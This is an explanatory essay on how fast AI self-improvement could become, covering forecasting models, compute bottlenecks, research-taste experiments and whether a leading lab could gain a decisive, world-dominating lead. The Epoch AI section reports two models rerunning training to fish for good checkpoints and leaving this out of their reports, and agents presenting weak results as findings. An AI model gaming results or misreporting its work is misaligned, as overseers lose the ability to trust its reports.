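The authors consider the ceiling their model's weakest input. One reader of the paper asked why the gain from better teaching material should be capped at 300 times rather than 3,000 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics hardly constrain it. He also worried that the equations and simulations would make guesses look like measurements. Davidson agreed that the real uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the model's range. When he raised the most optimistic estimate of how far learning could improve beyond the human level from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from about 15% to about 25%.

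The objection therefore weakens the 20% figure much more than the 60% figure. Three years of progress covers only three orders of magnitude, half the distance to even the lowest ceiling in the range. Whether ten years of progress is possible can depend on how high the ceiling is.

### Why the loop cannot become infinitely fast

Software progress could stop accelerating well before it reached a ceiling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that models of this kind treat improvement as continuous when it comes in rounds. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

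If each round of self-improvement takes a fixed time, or at least some minimum time, progress can be extremely fast but ability cannot become infinite by a particular date. Suppose a new system arrives every three months and each squares the ability of the one before. Ability would go from 10 to 100 in three months, to 10,000 in six and to 100 million in nine, but it would still be finite on every date. Ability can become infinite by a particular date only if the rounds shorten towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. They fit if each round takes half as long as the last, but not if later rounds take a half, a third, a quarter and so on as long as the first.

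Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described a loop of the faster kind in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years and then work twice as fast themselves, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. In this model, the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, and he expects accelerating progress to end when developers can no longer shorten them.

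His argument does not rule out three or even ten years of progress in one, but it makes the fastest runs of the Forethought model look doubtful. Even at the start of the median run, software doubles every eleven days while training a leading model takes three months, so AI systems would have to make many of the gains without training a new model from scratch. The authors say they allowed for training time when they chose the initial speed-up.

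Ord also gives a reason to think the forecast is too slow. The model counts how much research labour a company can run, so it describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter in ways that no number of extra copies would match, and they would presumably choose the best mix of more copies and smarter AI. Davidson and Houlden convert gains in capability into equivalent numbers of copies, but the conversion rests mostly on data about people and small AI models.

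### Faster and slower forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2013 that an intelligence explosion would take "months or years, or days or seconds". He drew on chess programs, economic growth and human evolution, in which modest changes to the brain seem to have brought very large gains in ability. Bostrom was less certain but found a transition of days or weeks plausible. Neither had data on modern machine learning. Training runs now last months, which makes the shortest of these times hard to believe unless AI can improve itself greatly without retraining.

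In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. They estimated how long human researchers would need for each step, and then how much AI would speed up the work. Forethought's rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast behind the scenario.

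The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has since moved towards slower forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers in research taste (skill in choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself without human help. The group thinks research taste would drive a software explosion, because once code takes almost no effort to produce, a company with limited compute gains most from running the right experiments.

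In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling in the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if research taste were the only thing improving. The result changed mainly because the group now estimates that AI gets better at research taste more slowly, based on how fast AI has passed through the human range at other skills. Doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations. Forethought's figure is about 60%, so the two groups disagree less than their median cases suggest.

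In episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gave a median estimate of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, but he thought it might well take ten. Forecasts appear to disagree partly because they use different starting and finishing points.

| Forecast | Starting point | Finishing point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
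| Lifland's odds in December 2025 (AI Futures Project) | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
| Lifland's interview (AXRP) | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence | Median 2 years, 80% within about 10 |
| Forethought | 900 times the research labour | Three years of progress at the recent pace | About 60% within 1 year |

Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best human at virtually every cognitive task, by twice the gap between the best human and a typical professional. Lifland's odds for December imply slightly faster progress than the model's odds of 26% and 43%, because he also expected AI to start automating chip design, factories and the wider economy.

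One of the two main reasons people expect a slower transition is that they think AI's effect on research will grow gradually. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the view that AI will speed up its own development slightly, then modestly, and only then dramatically, so that the path from human-level to far superhuman AI takes years. This is a good argument against an overnight jump, but it is weaker evidence about the length of the last stage, since the slight and modest stages may already be over when full automation arrives.

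The other reason is that the self-improvement loop may end quickly. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold, which is about one year of progress at the recent pace. The usual reason for such doubts is that research needs compute for experiments as well as ideas.

A forecast can also predict enormous progress over a period of years without an explosion. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, built a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) extends current trends in compute and algorithms without assuming that AI fully automates coding or acquires superhuman research taste. In the median case, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, and in most runs research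 output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

### What changed in 2026

Forecasters have revised their estimates of when self-improvement might begin more than their estimates of its speed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the group's simulations, an earlier start tends to go with faster self-improvement, though it does not by itself imply it.

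The AI Futures Project revised its estimates in a further update in the middle of the year. Its forecasting model now simulates the leading AI system's training run, because software improvements have no effect until a company trains a system with them. This makes the transition somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely, in line with Ord's argument. After seeing early results from a new test, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast AI gets better at research taste, which points to a faster transition. One of the forecasters also allowed a one-in-four chance that unknown steps in research would make the transition from automated coding to expert-level AI take at least six months. All of these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology permits.

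The group also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that AI had progressed about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. That supports the scenario's account of the years before full automation, but its prediction of a year of explosive progress remains untested.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites new estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. According to the paper, if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson is also an author, so the paper is not an entirely independent check on his earlier work.

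Much depends on r staying high. In the Forethought model's median run, r starts at 1.2 but falls below 1 within about five months, and progress never reaches 1.5 times its first-day speed. Past data can't show whether r would stay high or fall, because people did nearly all of the research that produced the data.

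## What could hold that speed down, and what do experiments show so far?

One assumption in the Forethought model is that a company can partly make up for a fixed supply of chips by putting more AI researchers to work. But researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method is better without training a model that way and comparing it with one trained the old way. Testing an idea on a large model takes a lot of chips. If research labour grew 900-fold overnight, many more ideas would have to be tested on the same chips. People call this the compute bottleneck.

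### Multiplying researchers but not chips

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs down will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard formula to AI research:

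F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the total research input, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), which is the version in Forethought's model.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights (γ = 0.5) and both start at 1, and labour then rises to 900 while compute stays at 1. With an elasticity of 1, research input rises to the square root of 900, which is 30. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so research input rises only to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/900), which is just under 2, and no amount of extra labour could raise it above 2.

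| Elasticity | Research input with 900 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 | None |
| 2.58 | About 300 | None |

When the elasticity is near 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the gain. Lowering it from 1 to 0.8 cuts the gain from 30-fold to 8-fold and limits how large the gain can get.

The elasticity also affects whether progress can keep accelerating. If it is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu show that algorithms could then improve explosively only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. That would mean a fixed staff of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace chips almost without limit, and whether progress keeps accelerating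 depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and chips are easy to substitute for each other.

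But the leading models were also growing, so a realistic test of a new idea needed more compute every year. In an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company could run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

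The estimates disagree because they rest on different assumptions about how large researchers' experiments need to be. Raw compute is the right measure if small experiments show what will work in large models, but the alternative version is closer to the truth if only large experiments can show this.

The data can't settle this. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that this could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate is based on better data but fails a check. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but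 doing so lowered it from 2.58 to about zero.

A newer theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models when AI labour can replace human labour in research but leaves the bottleneck in experiments to future research.

### Why an explosion might be short

Even with a low elasticity, there would be a burst of progress at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5 and Forethought's other inputs, full automation would make software research 1.5 to 2 times as fast, depending on how much the AI researchers duplicated each other's work. After that, more labour would hardly help, and each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Progress would return to its old pace once software had become 5 to 16 times as efficient. Erdil and Barnett's tenfold limit is about what one would expect under these assumptions.

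The reply is that good researchers can get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully and trying ideas on small models first. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed level of this skill gives only a single gain, so it doesn't change whether an explosion occurs. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at it, and in 2026 two researchers tested whether it does.

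### Choosing experiments better than the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems design experiments and learn from the results. It has eight research tasks, such as choosing the data for training a small language model. The AI system being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports back. This separates skill in choosing experiments from skill in programming. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an NVIDIA chip for data centres, and 120 hours in all.

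They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. An AI system scores 2 if it needs half as much compute as the best expert to reach the same result. The score is therefore a multiplier on compute, which is what the reply to the bottleneck argument requires.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. That is like taking about 17 hours to reach a result that took the best expert 40 hours. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since.

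Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign of this acceleration when they compared the models' final results, regardless of how much computing each model had used. On that measure, the leading models have improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling about every 14.6 months. So AI systems have quickly become better at reaching a good result early, but their final results have improved much more slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. Most adjusted or combined known methods. The test may partly explain this, because the experts' submissions contained no inventions either, and 40 hours on one chip allows little time or computing power for developing a new method.

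Jaffe and Sherburn ran two side experiments on whether thinking can replace chips. In one, they made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with its chip and cost 53% more to run, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. In the other, they asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since nobody needs to run an experiment whose result is already known. The best predictions were about halfway between a naive guess and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continued, models would not close 90% of that gap until late 2030. So AI systems can avoid some experiments by thinking, but for years they will probably still have to run most of the ones that matter.

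Each task also came with a fast, reliable score, which real research seldom offers. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn fed their result into the AI Futures Project's model. With Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, better research taste alone made each doubling faster than the last in 88% of simulations, up from 51%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn describe these figures as naive extrapolations. The figures rest on assumptions, including that the parts of research taste outside the test, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the parts inside it.

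### Research without a score to chase

Where researchers have tested those other parts, AI systems do much worse. In Anthropic's TASTE test, a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and must pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, while guessing would score 50%.

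Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents whole research questions. The questions came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, more money for chips, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

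The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. They started with ideas similar to the human authors' but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although their own automatic reviewers had rejected every draft. When those reviewers found a flaw, the agents usually added a caveat and carried on.

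Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

The agents in the main experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 in TasteVal, close to the best human experts. So a model can choose the next experiment nearly as well as an expert when someone else has defined the problem and the score, and still be unable to produce a publishable paper.

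Epoch AI ran a test that falls between these two kinds, asking for an invention with a measurable benefit. It gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and told each to find a new way of improving a model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

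Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own out. This could slow self-improvement, because people would have to check every result before building on it, and the human time available for checking does not grow with the number of AIs.

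The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included descriptions of the human method. The models still fell short of it, so a lack of ideas can't be the only problem.

Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 of its ordinary tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models earned 65% of the marks on average in October. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with the two strongest public models and four others, and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee.

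If human-equivalence means doing the whole job of a skilled researcher, AI therefore had not reached it in late 2026. It was ahead of experts at some parts of the job and well behind at others. These failures don't show that AI will take long to catch up. The models in the two studies of original research came out between May and July 2026, and by TasteVal's measure the leading models have been doubling their efficiency every three months.

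Because AI's skills improve unevenly, by the time it masters the last skill that researchers need, it will probably be far better than people at the skills it mastered first, including getting results from scarce chips. That would make compute less of a bottleneck, which is a reason to doubt that research would speed up by only 1.5 to 2 times. Until then, the missing skills will also limit the speed of research, since the work has to wait for people.

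### How fast is the frontier moving now?

The experiments above use small tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning had been gaining about 6 points a year. The top score rose from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

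Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, above the earlier trend. The gain of twelve points in five months is about twice the usual pace. This may overstate the change, because Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical method that same month, and a single record is weak evidence for a new trend.

A steady rise in the index can mean an accelerating rise in usefulness for research. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency with experiments has recently doubled with every 4.6-point rise. At 14 points a year, efficiency would grow eightfold each year.

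The most direct evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and they tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

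The estimate is imprecise. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Still, if the estimate is roughly right, AI systems that fail at original research can nearly double a company's pace. This makes the very low elasticities harder to believe, because with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could at most double research input. The comparison is rough because the formula holds compute fixed, while Anthropic's stock of chips was growing.

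AI progress can speed up without becoming self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for AI research to keep accelerating with no additional people or chips, each extra point on the ECI would have to make that research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the paper estimates that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and has lately been rising.

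That calculation left out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn added their own result and found that the feedback would be strong enough across most of the plausible range if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the feedback would be strong enough in only about half of the range, and nowhere in it once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. By this estimate, a small remaining need for people could prevent an explosion, though progress would still be fast.

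Researchers may find it harder to tell when that need disappears. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies could also choose to move more slowly than the technology allows. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed slowing AI development. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, a leading developer, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

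A scheme like this would turn one long acceleration into a series of steps with pauses between them. The length of each pause would depend on how quickly companies could make the next step safe. A faster research loop would only bring them to the next limit sooner.

It would need a measure of ability that everyone accepted. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He thought that using perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. A company could use reinforcement learning to make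 a model much better at research while its predictions of text, and so its official score, hardly changed.

The objection is serious because a poor measure might miss most of the gains in a software explosion. Even with better measures, the results would be hard to check. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's research was going, and Anthropic said it had removed evidence that "could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals who agreed to a limit would want to see that kind of evidence before trusting one another to keep to it.

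## Does faster self-improvement shorten a leader's advantage or enlarge it?

If AI companies don't agree to wait for one another, one of them will probably automate AI research a few months before the next. Its lead in capability would then grow, at least for a while, but its lead in time could grow, shrink or stay the same, depending on how fast the follower moves compared with the leader. The follower's relative speed would depend mostly on how many chips it has and how much it can learn from the leader's work.

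### A four-month lag, worked three ways

Suppose one company is four months ahead of another. All the cases below are illustrations, but the speeds come from Forethought's model. Before automation, software doubles every three months, so the leader's software is 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, times as good as the follower's. Then the leader automates its research, and its software starts to double eight times as fast, every 11.4 days. When the follower automates its own research four months later, the leader's software has doubled more than ten more times and is about 1,600 times as good as the follower's.

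What happens next depends on the follower's pace. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's, under two simplifying assumptions: speeds stay constant, and after twelve months the leader reaches a ceiling beyond which nobody can improve the software.

| Months since the leader automated research | Follower moves at the same pace | Follower moves at half the pace | Follower learns from the leader and moves a third faster |
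|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 65,000 | 140 |
| 12 (leader reaches the ceiling) | 1,600 | 2.6 million | 12 |
| 16 | 1 (level) | 65,000 | 1 (level) |
| Month when the follower reaches the ceiling | 16 | 28 | 13 |

A follower that takes the same path at the same pace is always four months behind. The capability gap stays at 1,600 until the leader runs out of improvements, and then closes within four months.

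If the follower moves at half the leader's pace, a path that takes the leader 12 months takes the follower 24, so a follower that starts four months late finishes 16 months late. The follower might be slower simply because it has fewer chips. In Forethought's equations, a company with about a third of the leader's compute would move at about half the leader's pace, because it could run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. By the same equations, a follower with a little over three times the leader's compute would complete the path in six months and reach the ceiling in month 10, two months before the leader.

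If the follower can use the leader's results, it can skip the dead ends and try only what worked. In the table, this cuts the time it takes from twelve months to nine and its lag from four months to one. It still faces the same 1,600-fold gap in month 4, because until then it has not automated its own research. It could avoid that gap only by obtaining the leader's methods or models earlier.

An advantage can be short in time and still large in capability. If self-improvement speeds up equally for the leader and its rivals, faster progress multiplies the capability gap but leaves the time lag unchanged. The lag changes only if one side moves faster than the other, and that depends on whether one assumes the leader's discoveries help only the leader or everyone.

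Eight software doublings equal a year of AI progress at the recent pace, so a gap of 1,600 times amounts to about sixteen months of progress, and the largest gap in the table, 2.6 million times, to less than three years. Those are big differences between two AI systems, but they are not obviously big enough to decide a contest between countries.

The gap also depends heavily on the size of the initial jump. If automation only doubled the speed of software progress, the leader would be about 6 times ahead after four months instead of 1,600 times. Whether progress then accelerates matters less over such a short time. With Forethought's median inputs, where progress speeds up at first, the leader would be about 5,500 times ahead in month 4. If the returns to software R&D started at 0.8 instead of 1.2, so that progress slowed from the start, the leader would be about 350 times ahead.

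The ceiling could be physical, or it could be a limit on AI's abilities that companies agree to, as Altman and Brockman proposed. The leader would have to stop at that limit, and followers could catch up. A leader would lose more than a follower by accepting the limit, which may make it harder to negotiate.

### Bostrom on speed and single leaders

The best-known argument that speed favours a single leader comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom compares how long the transition to superintelligence would take with the usual lag between competing projects. To gauge that lag, he gives very approximate estimates for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop.

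| Technology | First country | Months until the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. If the transition takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. For a transition of months or years, he thinks it "could easily go either way". Most recent forecasts fall in that middle range, so the historical comparison does not settle the question.

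Six races are a small sample, and they involved two superpowers spending heavily to beat each other. Other countries were much further behind. China first sent a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union and the United States. All six technologies also required a lot of new hardware. Bostrom suggests that mathematical discoveries may be a closer comparison to AI. British government cryptographers had two central ideas of modern encryption by the early 1970s, but academics did not discover them until 1976 and 1978. This lead lasted several years, and outsiders could not have measured it at the time.

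Two projects that go through the transition at overlapping times may still end up far apart in capability. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the distance between them grows when the one in front passes the top and speeds down the other side. In his worked example, the transition takes a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI starts to contribute more to its own improvement than outsiders do, which he calls the crossover point. The last three months are fast. The leader becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover point. The follower stays six months behind throughout, as would any follower that takes the same path at the same pace, but Bostrom thinks the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

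The example depends on the two projects not helping each other. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, questions this for the early months. In the discussion of her *Superintelligence 7* (2014), she points out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast then. A follower with access to the same outside work might therefore use those nine months to catch up.

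Bostrom compares imitation to cycling into a headwind, where the rider in front is slowed by the wind and shelters the one behind, unless that rider drops too far back. Similarly, a company that is far enough behind may not be able to use the leader's discoveries, because they are about a kind of system it doesn't have. If he is right, a follower may learn from a leader that is 2.5 times ahead but not from one that is 1,600 times ahead, and a lag that would have shrunk might grow instead.

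He also thinks an AI system could keep secrets better than a human organisation, because its parts would have no separate interests and no rival could poach or bribe them. That is plausible for an AI working alone, but a company that develops AI will still have human employees for some time, and a government could break it up, tax it heavily or take it over.

Paul Christiano argued the opposing view in a guest contribution to Grace's post. New technologies usually spread through the world, or at least through a country or a wartime alliance. A small group with a better technology will normally still do less research than everybody else combined, and it can earn more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself. Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such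 a jump conceivable but unlikely.

The gain a team would need depends on its size. A $1 billion team would need a ten-thousandfold gain to reach $10 trillion, while a company that already spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain. The objection is therefore weaker for very large companies than it was in 2014, when people could imagine a small team building the first superintelligence. Christiano also allowed that if people suddenly discovered that the ability to do AI research was worth far more than anything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them. He considered this unlikely too, since the change would have to take people by surprise, and he thought clearer communication and decision-making could make it much less likely.

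### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether innovations spread

Bostrom's argument had a predecessor in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" meant weeks or hours. The result, which he called "FOOM", would be an AI far more intelligent than anything else around, able to quickly deliver advances that would take humans decades.

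Hanson guessed that an economy of machine minds might double every week to every month, but he doubted that one project could get far ahead of all the others.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help make better tools. It sells a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

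Hanson thought the closest real case of a head start in self-improving tools was the work of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but this head start was not enough for it to race ahead. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it exceptionally productive, even at making tools. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

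From this he drew up a list of conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be wide if:

- success depends on a few crucial choices
- earlier wins make later ones easier
- laws stop competitors from sharing information.

A leader's advantage tends to be narrow if information leaks, if competitors share standards that help them understand what leaks, or if they buy supplies from one another. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life mainly because information had come to leak much more easily, and he expected this to continue.

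Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers without changing their brains, whereas an AI could redesign its own mind. He complained that Hanson ignored the inner workings of future minds and treated them as similar to people but cheaper and more numerous. In Yudkowsky's view, more minds are no substitute for better ones, just as four chimpanzees can't match one human even though a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's.

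The two men therefore disagreed about what AI progress consists of. If it comes from a few deep insights, the project that finds them first could leave everyone behind, but if it takes thousands of small improvements, no project is likely to find most of them alone. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still expects intelligence to advance through lots of little things, as living organisms and industry do. He says he would like to see examples of single large innovations that greatly improved performance.

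Recent evidence mostly fits Hanson's account of how AI improves. In the TasteVal experiments, nearly all the gains came from adjusting or combining known methods. But his conclusion follows less easily once AI does the research. In Engelbart's time, a company that wanted thousands of small insights had to rely on a community because it couldn't employ enough people. Forethought's automated company has 900 times the research labour of its human staff. A workforce that size might find the small improvements itself, and its owner would have no need to publish them. Progress could then be gradual, as Hanson expects, and still happen mostly in one place.

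This does less to weaken Hanson's point about trade. A company that buys its chips, data and electricity from others can pay more for them if it sells what it makes.

### Hoarded innovations

Kokotajlo took up that problem in 2019. If progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, he argued, one of many competing projects might still get far enough ahead to take over the world. He put the chance of this at 30% or more. His argument runs in three steps:

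1. At that speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is worth as much as a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution, and would probably be decisive.
2. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.
3. A leading AI project has a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for a few years while everything accelerates.

People often told him that no project could do this unless it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. He replied with a simple model in which each project either publishes or hoards its innovations, and can use all the public ones plus its own private ones. Suppose the public pool holds 1,000 innovations, the leader has hoarded 100, and nine rivals have hoarded 80 each. The rivals have 720 private innovations between them, but since none can use the others', each has 1,080 to work with, while the leader has 1,100. If having more innovations helps a project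 find the next one, the leader will extend its lead over each rival, even though the rivals together discover much more than it does.

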